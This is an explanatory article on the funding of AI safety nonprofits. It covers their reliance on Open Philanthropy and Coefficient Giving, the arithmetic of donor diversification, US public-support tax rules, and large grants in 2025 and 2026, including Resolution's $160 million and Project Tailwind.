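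The estimate is one adviser's impression of a single round, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the June decision. Todd's categories also included political campaigns, which foundations can't legally fund, and think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem under American influence. Some of these groups would have faced a higher bar even without the decision. Todd also included groups that Open Philanthropy had rejected on their merits, and a higher bar elsewhere is less of a loss for them.

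Todd also guessed that many groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. This fits McAleese's count for 2024, which implies that donors other than Open Philanthropy supplied 28% of that money. Tallinn's fund was the largest of these other donors, so an AI safety group that Good Ventures wouldn't fund often came to depend on Tallinn, who had less to give and many more groups asking for it.

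## The case for more funders, and what stands in the way

Several groups that replaced Good Ventures' funding ended up with another single main donor. Spreading a budget over many donors is harder. By late 2024 almost everyone in the discussion, including Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, wanted groups to do it, but they disagreed about how many groups could manage it and what those groups would have to give up.

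### How much protection several funders give

A group with several funders is more likely to survive when one of them changes course. If, for example, each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, a group that gets all its money from one funder has a 10% chance each year of losing more than half its income.

Now suppose four funders each supply a quarter of the budget and decide independently. The group loses more than half its income only if at least three of them leave in the same year. The chance that exactly three leave is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.36%, and the chance that all four leave is 0.01%, so the total is about 0.4%. But smaller losses become more common, because the chance that at least one funder leaves is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Both groups lose 10% of their income a year on average, but the group with four funders loses it in smaller amounts, which it can probably survive.

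The largest funder's share of a group's money matters more than the number of funders. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing, a group that gets 80% of its money from one funder and 1% from each of 20 others has a 10% chance of losing over half its funding. If the largest funder supplies 40% and three others supply 20% each, the chance is 2.8%. Much of the protection therefore comes from getting the largest share below half, the point at which Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy used to get nervous.

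These estimates hold only if funders leave for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is also a 5% yearly chance of a shock that makes them all leave at once, such as a crash in AI shares they all own. The chance of losing over half the funding becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, with one funder, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0037, or 5.4%, with four.

| Where the income comes from | Chance of losing over half, independent funders | With a 5% chance of a shock to all funders |
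|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 14.5% |
| One funder with 80%, 20 donors with 1% each | 10% | 14.5% |
| One funder with 40%, three with 20% each | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Four funders with 25% each | 0.4% | 5.4% |

Without the shock, having four equal funders instead of one makes losing over half the funding 27 times less likely. With the shock, it is only 2.7 times less likely, and adding a fifth funder of the same kind would hardly help. Having different kinds of funders would help more. If the shock left two of the four untouched, the chance of losing over half the funding would fall from 5.4% to 1.3%.

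Funders can also influence one another. Animal welfare advocates, whose groups also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, worried that if it left, other donors would take that as a bad sign and leave too. They also saw that a new large donor might make it easier for Open Philanthropy to leave, since it would no longer be abandoning anyone. Adding a second funder would then give the groups little protection.

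### A second opinion

In October 2025, a month before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy argued for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It wrote that it and Good Ventures accounted for a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to start funding technical research, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which chooses its grants independently, had funded some of that work in the meantime.

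But a new donor who takes advice from the same people adds money and not much of a second opinion. A group with four donors who all used Open Philanthropy's advice would look well diversified in its accounts, but it could lose all four if one grantmaker thought poorly of its work. The donors do make their own decisions, and Open Philanthropy also offered to introduce them to independent funds, which reduces the risk. Still, a group judging how diversified its funding is should count advisers as well as donors.

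More funders also make it easier for harmful projects to find money. Suppose each funder rejects half of the good projects it sees and approves a tenth of the harmful ones. If four funders review each project independently instead of one, the share of good projects that go without money falls from 50% to about 6%, but the share of harmful projects that at least one funder approves rises from 10% to about 34%.

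Whether having more funders is worth the risk depends on how much damage a bad project can do. A failed alignment experiment mostly wastes money, so for ordinary research the extra chances of funding are worth having. The case is weaker for work that could speed up dangerous AI abilities or turn a government against the whole field, because funders who rejected the project would suffer the consequences too.

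### Freedom to disagree with the funder

GiveWell and Habryka both warned that a group can lose its independence if it fears losing a main funder. A group with four equal funders risks only a quarter of its income by offending one of them.

A group with four funders also has four funders it might offend. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager, who study nonprofit finances, leave open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*. Much depends on whether the funders dislike the same things. If one objects to work on digital minds and another to criticism of AI companies, a cautious group will avoid both subjects. It will have more freedom only if it is willing to lose a quarter of its income occasionally.

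Donors from outside effective altruism may pull a group further from its original work. In the late 2024 discussion, one commenter warned that groups courting such donors would face pressure to do more of what those donors cared about. The risk is especially high for a group working on the theory of alignment, because few outsiders can judge that work and the group may have to offer them something more familiar. But depending on Open Philanthropy had a similar effect in 2023 and 2024, when the easiest way to get technical funding was to propose a benchmark.

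### Credibility in policy work

Policy groups have another reason to care who funds them. Coefficient Giving argues that a policy group's funding affects whom it can influence, so a right-of-centre group benefits from donors known to be right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. For this reason, Open Philanthropy usually advised donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money in a single fund.

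This is a good argument for some kinds of donor, but not for more donors in general. Adding more Californian technology billionaires as donors would do little for a think tank in Brussels, for example. The argument also applies less to technical alignment groups, since an experiment that others can repeat is equally convincing whoever paid for it. Groups that test AI models for governments fall in between, because officials may have to trust results they can't check.

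Keeping donors separate also makes more work for grantees. A group can approach a pooled fund once, while 20 independent donors may each want a conversation, a proposal and a yearly report. An adviser can take on some of that work, but the group then depends on the adviser.

### Two to five times as cost-effective?

Open Philanthropy also told prospective donors that it could typically recommend grants it believed were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning those that only just qualified for funding. The first reason it gave was that Good Ventures turned down some excellent projects, which other donors could then fund.

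It also argued that AI safety as a whole was short of money. It put philanthropic funding to limit climate risks at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an estimate of $450 million to $750 million, four to seven times McAleese's count for the same year, so the two must cover different things. But a field can receive less money than another and still have few good projects waiting for funding, as Favaloro's colleagues found when they looked for technical grants they were missing.

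Open Philanthropy had a stake in this claim, because it was inviting people who could give at least $250,000 a year to use its advice. It published no calculation to support the range. Still, the claim is plausible, given Todd's estimate that groups in the categories Good Ventures wasn't funding faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high. The best project without a funder should be better than one that only just clears that bar, so a somewhat higher range for recommended grants makes sense. Neither estimate would hold for long if many new donors funded the best projects.

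Matching may explain part of the range. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their funding to come from any single source. If a group won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each new dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

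The matched dollar isn't free, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else. Suppose its marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the group does *v* units. The outside donor's dollar does *v* units directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth *v*, so the total effect is

*v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1.

If a grant to the group does only as much good as the marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the match adds nothing. If *v* is 1.5, the outside dollar does 2 units of good, and if *v* is 3, it does 5. A one-to-one match could therefore explain Open Philanthropy's whole range if the matched grants are 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal one. The match can't explain the figure for projects that Good Ventures refuses to fund, because Good Ventures won't match gifts to them.

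### Can most groups diversify?

The person who calculated that Open Philanthropy supplied 89% of effective altruism's funding in 2023 used the figure to argue that most groups can't diversify. If his figure is right, Open Philanthropy also supplied an average of 89% of each group's budget, weighted by budget size. A group can reduce its reliance on Open Philanthropy by attracting other donors, but those donors then have less to give to other groups.

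By this argument, groups with budgets under about $500,000 can diversify their funding because they hardly affect the average. Groups with budgets of $500,000 to $5 million will find it harder, and for larger ones it is basically impossible.

He thought ordinary donors couldn't change this much. He estimated that effective altruism had about 10,000 members, a tenth of whom had chosen well-paid jobs to donate, and that they could give perhaps $25 million to $50 million a year, while the movement was distributing nearly $1 billion. A commenter pointed out that the tally left out a large donor to the commenter's employer. He replied that even another donor the size of Tallinn's fund would lower the 89% only to about 85%.

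The arithmetic is right if groups get no money from outside the set of donors he counted. He called this a simplification, and several readers thought it was too strong. If *F* is what the main funder gives, *D* is what the other counted donors give, and *E* is income from outside, such as governments, companies, customers and other foundations, then

average share = *F* ÷ (*F* + *D* + *E*).

For the whole movement, *F* was $691 million and *D* was about $87 million, so *E* would have to be about $604 million a year to bring the average down to half. That is a lot to expect from outsiders, especially for causes such as shrimp welfare, one of his examples.

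AI safety was much closer to that point. In McAleese's count for 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million and other philanthropic donors gave $24.7 million. Another $38.9 million from other sources would have brought Open Philanthropy's average share down to half. The same count included $22.9 million from government and company-backed programmes, which left a gap of $16 million. New nonprofits couldn't get all of that money, since much of it paid for defined projects, but the argument is still far weaker for AI safety than for the movement as a whole.

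The average also doesn't show which groups depend on the main funder. Suppose Open Philanthropy had spent $40 million paying the entire budgets of some university labs and large institutes. It would have had $23.6 million left for everyone else, compared with $24.7 million from the other philanthropic donors, so its average share of the remaining budgets would have been 49%. A university lab can probably survive the loss of a funder better than a two-year-old nonprofit can. But donors would have to coordinate to divide their funding this way, and much of the other donors' money actually went to groups that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding at all.

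Other readers argued that a dollar from outside the movement does more good than one from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would usually have spent its dollar on another project, whereas outsiders would mostly have spent or donated theirs in ways the movement values less. A group that attracts many outside donors, as these readers said GiveWell had, is therefore worth more than one that produces identical research entirely with Open Philanthropy's money.

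### Spending less, or selling something

The same writer recommended looking for new donors over the long term, spending somewhat less, selling more services, and otherwise accepting the dependence. He opposed splitting Open Philanthropy into several independent funders, because the new funders would duplicate one another's work and the donors wouldn't agree to the split.

A group can reduce its dependence on one funder by spending less, without raising new money. A group that gets half its income from Open Philanthropy could do without that funder by halving its costs. Groups that depend on it more heavily would need severe cuts. Suppose the group that spends $1.5 million a year gets $1.2 million, or 80%, from one funder and $300,000 from others. To bring the main funder's share down to half, it would have to cut its budget by 60%, to $600,000.

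That would be a bad trade even if it removed all risk. If the main funder had a 10% chance of leaving at the start of each year, and the full-sized group closed for good when it left, the group would still do, on average, the equivalent of 3.7 years of full-sized work over five years. The smaller group would do the equivalent of two years, even if it never lost a donor, and would take about 20 years to catch up with the full-sized group's average total. On these numbers, a group should diversify by raising additional money rather than giving up money it already has.

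Groups could make smaller cuts, for example to catered lunches and staff retreats, but salaries are harder to reduce. One commenter wanted higher pay when funding was uncertain, because someone who might lose their job has to save for a period without income or a career change. Unstable funding may therefore make each researcher more expensive.

Selling services shows whether anyone wants them. But the people who would benefit most from alignment research include future generations, who can't pay for it. A group that needs sales may also choose the research that sells best. Even FAR.AI, which does some consulting, gets very little of its income that way.

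### The time it takes to find donors

Suppose an application to any funder takes about 20 hours, as it does at Coefficient Giving, and one in five succeeds. Finding three more funders would take 15 applications and 300 hours, or about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. That is roughly 3% of a year's work for a staff of five and 8% for a staff of two, so the burden is heaviest for the small groups that, according to the weighted-average argument, could diversify most easily.

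Some groups can't afford to start looking for other funders. A worker at an animal advocacy group described losing about $20,000 a year from Animal Charity Evaluators, which had supported it for four years. Donors had paid for projects and often gave less than the group requested, so nobody had time to look for other donors. When the group asked Animal Charity Evaluators to help pay for fundraising, it was told that the funder generally considered such grants risky but didn't rule them out.

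New income can also reduce existing income, which economists call crowd-out. Hung and Hager give the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop, feels that this was enough, and ignores a request for a donation. The museum makes $15 on the book but loses a $150 gift. Most research on crowd-out concerns government contracts, but an alignment group with a billionaire's backing may have a similar problem if smaller donors assume it doesn't need their money.

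A large funder's approval may also attract other donors. One commenter thought that people in effective altruism treated a grant from Open Philanthropy as a mark of high status. This could help a group with such a grant find its next donor, but it makes it harder for groups that Open Philanthropy has turned down to find other funders, even though they need them most.

### How other nonprofits get their money

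In 2019, Hung and Hager published a meta-analysis combining many earlier studies on whether nonprofits with more varied income are in better financial health. They explain in Nonprofit Quarterly that varied income helped in some studies, made no difference in others, and did harm in others. The results differ partly because researchers measure different things, such as growth, stability, spending or survival, and a group can easily do better on one and worse on another.

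Later research hasn't settled whether diversifying income helps nonprofits. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* used tax records from 11,335 organisations between 2003 and 2020 and found that diversification harmed their finances. Doctoral research at the University of Georgia found that diversification made income steadier in normal times but helped less in a recession, as one would expect if a recession hits several sources at once.

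Large nonprofits have mostly grown by concentrating on one type of funding. Foster and Fine (2007), in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, looked at 144 American nonprofits founded in or after 1970 that had reached $50 million in yearly revenue. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, such as government money or corporate gifts, which supplied just over 90% of their income on average.

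A group can specialise in one type of funding and still diversify, because that type can include many funders. Population Services International, a global health organisation, got more than 90% of its money from one US government agency when its revenue was about $4 million. By the time its revenue had passed $200 million, most of its money still came from governments and international bodies, but these now included Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United Nations. An alignment group that did the same would keep raising money from philanthropists, whom it already knows how to approach, but would look for several of them.

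Its funders still influenced what it did. Its staff called work that funders wanted but that fell outside its mission "mush", and inefficient work within its mission "yuck", and they tracked how much of each they did. Most of the organisations Foster and Fine studied reported that their main type of funding had restricted their work in some way.

Foster and Fine looked only at nonprofits that had become large, so their results can't show how many others specialised and failed. They also found little sign that foundations could support growth on this scale, since foundations were the main source of funding for only two of the 110 nonprofits.

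A 2024 follow-up article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review examined 297 large nonprofits founded since 1990. Of these, 269 had one dominant category of income, which for 33 of them was gifts of $10,000 or more from foundations and individuals. According to the article, organisations that depend on such gifts need commitments lasting several years, or they may be financially vulnerable.

Small nonprofits are closer in size to most alignment groups. *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025) covers a random sample of 175 nonprofits in civil rights, the environment and youth services. At least 74% got half or more of their income from one category of funding, and this was unrelated to their size. Civil rights groups relied mainly on foundations, as alignment groups do. But organisations that depend on foundations often work hard to find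 many of them, and a civil rights group has far more foundations to approach than an alignment group does.

### When US tax law requires more donors

American tax law gives some charities another reason to diversify their funding. A charity that relies on donations usually has to show broad public support, or the Internal Revenue Service may classify it as a private foundation. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income and follow stricter rules, and other foundations have to supervise grants to them more closely.

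Under the usual public-support test in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), at least one third of a charity's support over five years must come from governments, other public charities and the general public. A charity that falls short can still pass with 10% if other facts show that it is publicly supported. Money from any one person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and close relatives count as one donor. A charity with no government or public-charity money therefore needs at least 17 donors to reach one third.

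Suppose the group with an income of $1.5 million a year has received $7.5 million over five years, $6 million of it directly from Good Ventures. The 2% limit is $150,000, so only that much of Good Ventures' money counts. If the other $1.5 million came from public charities and small donors, all of it counts. Public support is then $1.65 million, or 22%, and the group has to rely on the 10% rule. If the other $1.5 million came in equal parts from two rich individuals, only $150,000 from each counts. Public support is then only 6%, and the group fails both versions of the test.

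Even if all other funding counts in full, Good Ventures can directly supply at most about 69% of the budget before the group's public support drops below one third. But the 2% limit doesn't apply to money from publicly supported charities, so grants through donor-advised funds count in full.

A new charity counts as publicly supported for its first five years, whatever its income looks like. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a group that would have failed the public support test on those five years must pass it on years two to six to keep its status in the sixth. A group that started in 2022 and uses calendar years could therefore lose its status as early as 2027.

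The IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011) explains that a charity risks becoming a private foundation only if it fails the public support test two years in a row, because passing in one year also covers the next. A charity can also leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation, meaning a large and unexpected gift from someone with no close connection to it. This exclusion could help with a surprise donation, but probably not with a main funder's regular support. The test therefore matters most to groups that are more than five years old and get over two thirds of their money directly from one private foundation.

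### Partial remedies

A group that can't find more funders can still try to get more time to replace the one it has, and the cheapest way is a notice period. If the only funder of the group in the example promises to continue for 12 months after announcing that it will leave, the group can count on another $1.5 million. The promise costs the funder nothing extra unless it decides to leave. The Shrimp Welfare Project had 18 months, which was long enough to find a replacement. But a funder can't give notice of its own collapse, and FTX's grantees had almost none.

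Exit grants also give groups time to find new funders, but the departing funder usually decides their size only when it is leaving. A grant as small as Lightcone's may run out before a group wins its first grant from a new funder.

A multi-year grant protects a group less as it nears its end. If a funder decides at a random moment during a three-year grant that it won't renew, the group has 18 months left on average, but it may have only a few weeks. A funder can avoid this by adding another year each year, so that the group always has at least two years of funding left. The group can then also disagree with the funder for a while without running out of money. But the funder can't move the committed money if a better group appears.

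Reserves are the best protection against a shock that hits every funder, because the group already has the money. Suppose a year's reserve gives a group with one funder a 60% chance of finding a replacement before it has to close. Its yearly chance of closing then falls from 10% to 4%. If we include the 5% chance of a shared shock, and assume no replacement is available after one, the chance of closing falls from 14.5% to 8.8%. That is still higher than the 5.4% chance that a group with four equal funders and no reserve loses over half its income. The reserve also costs $1.5 million, which could have funded a second group of the same size for a year. Groups that live on project grants usually can't save that much.

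Unlike these measures, a cap on one funder's share of a group's budget can give the group a second opinion on its work, because the group has to persuade another donor. If other donors give *D* and the cap is *c*, the group's largest possible budget is *D* ÷ (1 − *c*). With $300,000 from other donors, a 50% cap allows a budget of $600,000 and an 80% cap allows $1.5 million. With nothing from other donors, any cap below 100% allows no budget, so a strict cap would stop many new alignment groups from starting.

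A funder could instead pay the full budget at first and lower its share over several years. The tax test already works roughly like this for groups that Good Ventures funds directly, with no limit for the first five years and then a limit of about 69%. But a falling cap helps only if other donors have appeared by the time it takes effect. If they haven't, the funder has to choose between breaking its own rule and shrinking a group whose work it still wants to support.

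## 2025 and 2026: larger grants from the same funder

In 2025 Open Philanthropy was looking for other donors to share the cost of AI safety, but its own spending on the field was also rising fast, with technical grants growing from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In July 2026 a single grant to a nonprofit about a month old exceeded the 2025 total.

### The open call of 2025

The growth began with a call for technical research that Open Philanthropy opened in early 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Applicants could ask for anything from credit to use commercial AI models to funding to start a research organisation, and had until 15 April to apply.

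Coefficient Giving credits the call with helping to more than triple its technical giving that year. The $157 million was split among more than 200 grants, so the average was below $785,000, less than half the average AI safety grant in McAleese's earlier count. It is unclear how much of the $111 million increase came through the call. For the call, staff used a faster approval process that other teams later considered copying.

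The call seems to have helped existing researchers more than founders. According to Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025), it set a higher bar for new organisations, and Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, received two grants. One professor is weak evidence, but the funder's staff later described the same problem in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writing that they hadn't received good applications for many critical gaps in the field. They had closed an open call to free time for seeking out founders themselves, which takes far more work per dollar granted.

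### Advice for other donors, and a new name

By October 2025 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Its partnerships team had grown from two people to ten in about a year. In March it had typically advised people who wanted to give at least $1 million a year, but by October it had lowered the minimum to $250,000. It offered donors lists of grants matched to their interests and help judging projects.

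In 2025, other donors gave $200 million on the funder's advice. Their total giving to AI safety is unknown, and some of the $200 million probably went to other causes, since the funder's two best-known joint funds were for lead poisoning and economic growth. In 2026, the funder's staff wrote that they were advising dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give.

The new name, adopted in November 2025, was partly meant to attract such donors. Coefficient Giving explained that many outsiders still saw Open Philanthropy as synonymous with Good Ventures. It had also met journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI, and potential grantees who thought it was part of the Open Society Foundations. "Open" had once referred partly to its practice of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, which it had given up as it grew.

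The organisation also turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. This gave donors more control over which causes received their money, even when the staff would have divided it differently. Berger had already warned in March 2025 that it was increasingly wrong to think of the organisation as a single funder making decisions from the top. He also wrote that its grants database generally left out other donors' gifts. The database could therefore understate how much of a group's income depended on the organisation's advice.

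### Several donors with one adviser

Donors who share Good Ventures' adviser can protect a group if Good Ventures loses interest in its work, but not if the adviser's staff do. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that Good Ventures drops a group and a separate 5% chance that the adviser's staff turn against it. A group funded entirely by Good Ventures on that advice has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) of losing all its money. If half its money comes from other donors who follow the same adviser, the chance falls to 5%, because the group loses everything only if the adviser's staff turn against it. If that half comes instead from a donor with a separate adviser and the same risks, the chance is about 1%.

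The example assumes that donors always follow the advice, which they don't. But a donor who relies on one adviser is unlikely to hear about projects the adviser rejected, so turning down some recommendations isn't much of a second opinion.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked as AI safety grantmakers. In November 2026, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 43 Coefficient Giving staff on AI-focused grant teams. If only 20 of them chose grants, they would be a third to two thirds of Hazell's total. A colleague, commenting on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, credited one Coefficient Giving grantmaker with funding dozens of projects, many by researchers who wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety.

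The independent funders also have ties to this small group. Schmidt Sciences' advisory board for AI safety includes Cotra, who used to run Open Philanthropy's technical grants, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving gave Longview Philanthropy early general support. These people may still disagree about a particular applicant, but a founder who applies to several funders can't assume their decisions are independent.

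In 2026 Moskovitz began giving through several advisers. He joined Tallinn as a second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main round. He was also among the donors to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Both have their own evaluators, so a group that Coefficient Giving has rejected can now get Moskovitz's money through them. But a group with grants from both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be relying on Moskovitz for part of each grant.

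A long list of funders can also hide how much one of them provides. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund among the main supporters behind the group's commitments for 2025. If those commitments include Coefficient Giving's $28.7 million grant from that September, it provided up to 96% of the total, and would still have provided 82% if the total was $35 million.

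### Resolution's $160 million

In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would put their time into creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. But six months later, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's commitments for technical safety, security and training people for the field had grown from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone.

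The funder's leaders had come to think that AI might transform the world within a few years. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled that she had long been more drawn to global health and hadn't fully felt her colleagues' urgency about AI. The pace of progress changed her mind. The donors had dropped some areas in 2024 for lack of conviction. Growing conviction about AI now made it easier to spend more on it.

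The staff also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. In one case, the staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The largest grant went to Resolution, an alignment nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving and formerly called Sequent. It started in June 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment and to combine that work with rigorous experiments. It aims to give people more confidence that an AI system is safe, or to show why such confidence is hard to reach.

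Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

The whole grant is nearly six times the $28 million that Barnes counted for technical grants in 2024 up to October. It is about three and a half times the funder's own figure for that full year, and slightly more than all the funder's technical grants in 2025. Resolution didn't announce how long the grant would last, and if it spends the money over several years, these comparisons exaggerate the grant's annual size. Spread over three years, the base would be $36 million a year.

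Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start. Resolution hopes to raise even larger sums from a mixture of sources once it has shown some success. Few funders could replace the first grant. Replacing it at $36 million a year would take more than half of what Tallinn's fund recommended for 114 organisations in its main 2026 round.

A smaller start would have reduced this risk but also changed the project. Resolution wants a critical mass of researchers in several related areas and enough computing power to work at roughly the pace of the AI companies. It pays well above the usual nonprofit and academic rates. Recruiting such a team would be hard while raising money in grants of a few hundred thousand dollars each. If Coefficient Giving had capped its share at half, Resolution, which had no other donors, would have had to raise at least $108 million elsewhere to match the base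 grant.

Losing the conditional money is a smaller risk than not being renewed, because a group that hires fewer people also has fewer salaries to pay. Non-renewal could also affect other groups, because Resolution will use a small part of the base grant to fund outside alignment research and infrastructure it shares with the field. Those recipients will have a new group judging their work, but their money will still come from Coefficient Giving.

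### Larger budgets for existing groups

Coefficient Giving also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more, including money for computing and higher salaries. In September 2026 it wrote that its staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over the next two years. This may be the same support as the $36 million grant that Stan reported, since $36 million a year for two years would be $72 million.

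Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, more than double what the funder had given it in the previous four. The yearly average rose to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Epoch is using the money to roughly triple its capacity and add work on the economics of AI.

This kind of growth can make a group much more dependent on its main funder even if it loses no other donors. Take the group with yearly costs of $1.5 million, of which other donors pay $300,000. If its main funder pays for it to triple in size and the other donors give the same as before, the main funder's share rises from 80% to 93%. A reserve of $1.5 million would then cover four months of costs instead of 12. The other donors would also have to triple their giving to keep the main funder's share at 80%.

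Coefficient Giving argues for growing now because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. It also expects more philanthropic money to arrive and wants groups to be ready to use it. This reasoning makes sense if the new donors appear soon. If they don't, Coefficient Giving will have to keep funding the larger groups or make them shrink.

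### Project Tailwind

Unlike the 2025 call, Project Tailwind, launched on 9 September 2026, is meant mainly for founders. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to test an idea and build a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed, to launch and expand an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
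| Scale, for exceptional founders or proven groups | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not fixed |

A grant at the top of the first range could fund the group that spends $125,000 a month for 16 months. Founders can receive pre-seed money before they have a legal entity, and can apply for the next stage whenever their work is going well, perhaps after three months. Applying early reduces the risk of running out of money during a long renewal, if the funder's staff still like the work.

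Founders can propose their own ideas or choose from a published list. Strong candidates may go straight to a short pitch meeting, with a decision soon after. Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer everyone, and it automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated. It also looks for founders through talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals, according to its *About Project Tailwind*. Founders without contacts can apply, but those a scout already knows probably have a better chance of being noticed.

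Under this approach the funder may choose the problem, find the founder and provide the first money. A group created this way will find it harder than most to disagree with its funder. Berger warned in his March letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who only carry out the funder's plan. But some of these groups would not exist without such help, and a founder has few other places to get several million dollars. Halcyon Futures, which helps start AI safety organisations, offers nonprofits up to $3 million in seed money, which would be a small grant in the second of Tailwind's three stages.

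### Coefficient Giving's share of the field

Coefficient Giving later gave a figure of $168 million for 2024, more than two and a half times what McAleese found in its published grants. If his estimate of $24.7 million from other philanthropic donors is left unchanged, the new figure would raise the funder's share for that year from 72% to 87%. He probably undercounted the other donors' giving too, so the true share may have been lower than 87%.

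*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these rough figures for 2025 and 2026, in millions of dollars. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic and Astralis are European grantmakers.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
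| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

The 2025 share would be 67% without an $85 million fund that covers catastrophic risks more generally. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders give to one another. But on any reasonable reading of these figures, Coefficient Giving provided at least about two thirds of the money in 2025, despite its efforts to bring in other donors.

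The fall to 54% in 2026 is much less certain, because it depends on what other funders planned to give. By 1 November OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it later removed, and Macroscopic's $100 million includes other causes such as animal welfare. If OpenAI Foundation gave nothing by the end of the year, and Longview and Macroscopic gave the same amounts as in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 72%.

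The couple would supply 56% of the expected total, slightly more than their adviser's share. This includes the roughly $1 billion in AI grants that Coefficient Giving's staff expected from Good Ventures alone in 2026, the $29 million that Moskovitz gave through Tallinn's fund, and the roughly $5 million he planned to give through Lightcone Commons.

Government and company money remained small by comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million when the institute published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If those 60 grants used all of it, they averaged £450,000. Resolution's grant was more than four times the project's total. The project's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In the United States,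 the government's AI Forge programme offered universities about $1.5 million for a year of research. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years.

A new alignment group also can't apply for most of the money in the table. OpenAI Foundation had no application route for AI safety work, Astralis took no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic didn't respond to most proposals. Among funders other than Coefficient Giving, those that accepted general applications expected to give about $142 million in 2026, a sixth of the combined total. Roughly $34 million of the $142 million came from Moskovitz. Several of these funders make only small grants. Manifund's largest grant, $500,000, would last four months at the group that spends $125,000 a month.

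## 2026: when the funders' wealth comes from AI companies

Many of the donors who may soon join Coefficient Giving in funding AI safety own shares in AI companies. Alignment groups would have more funders to approach, but one bad year for those companies could shrink most of the funders' wealth at once. Some of the groups test or criticise the same companies' products, so people have begun to ask whether they can do so fairly.

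### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price, that 80% was worth $112 billion, about 60 times what all the main AI safety funders together expected to give in 2026 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

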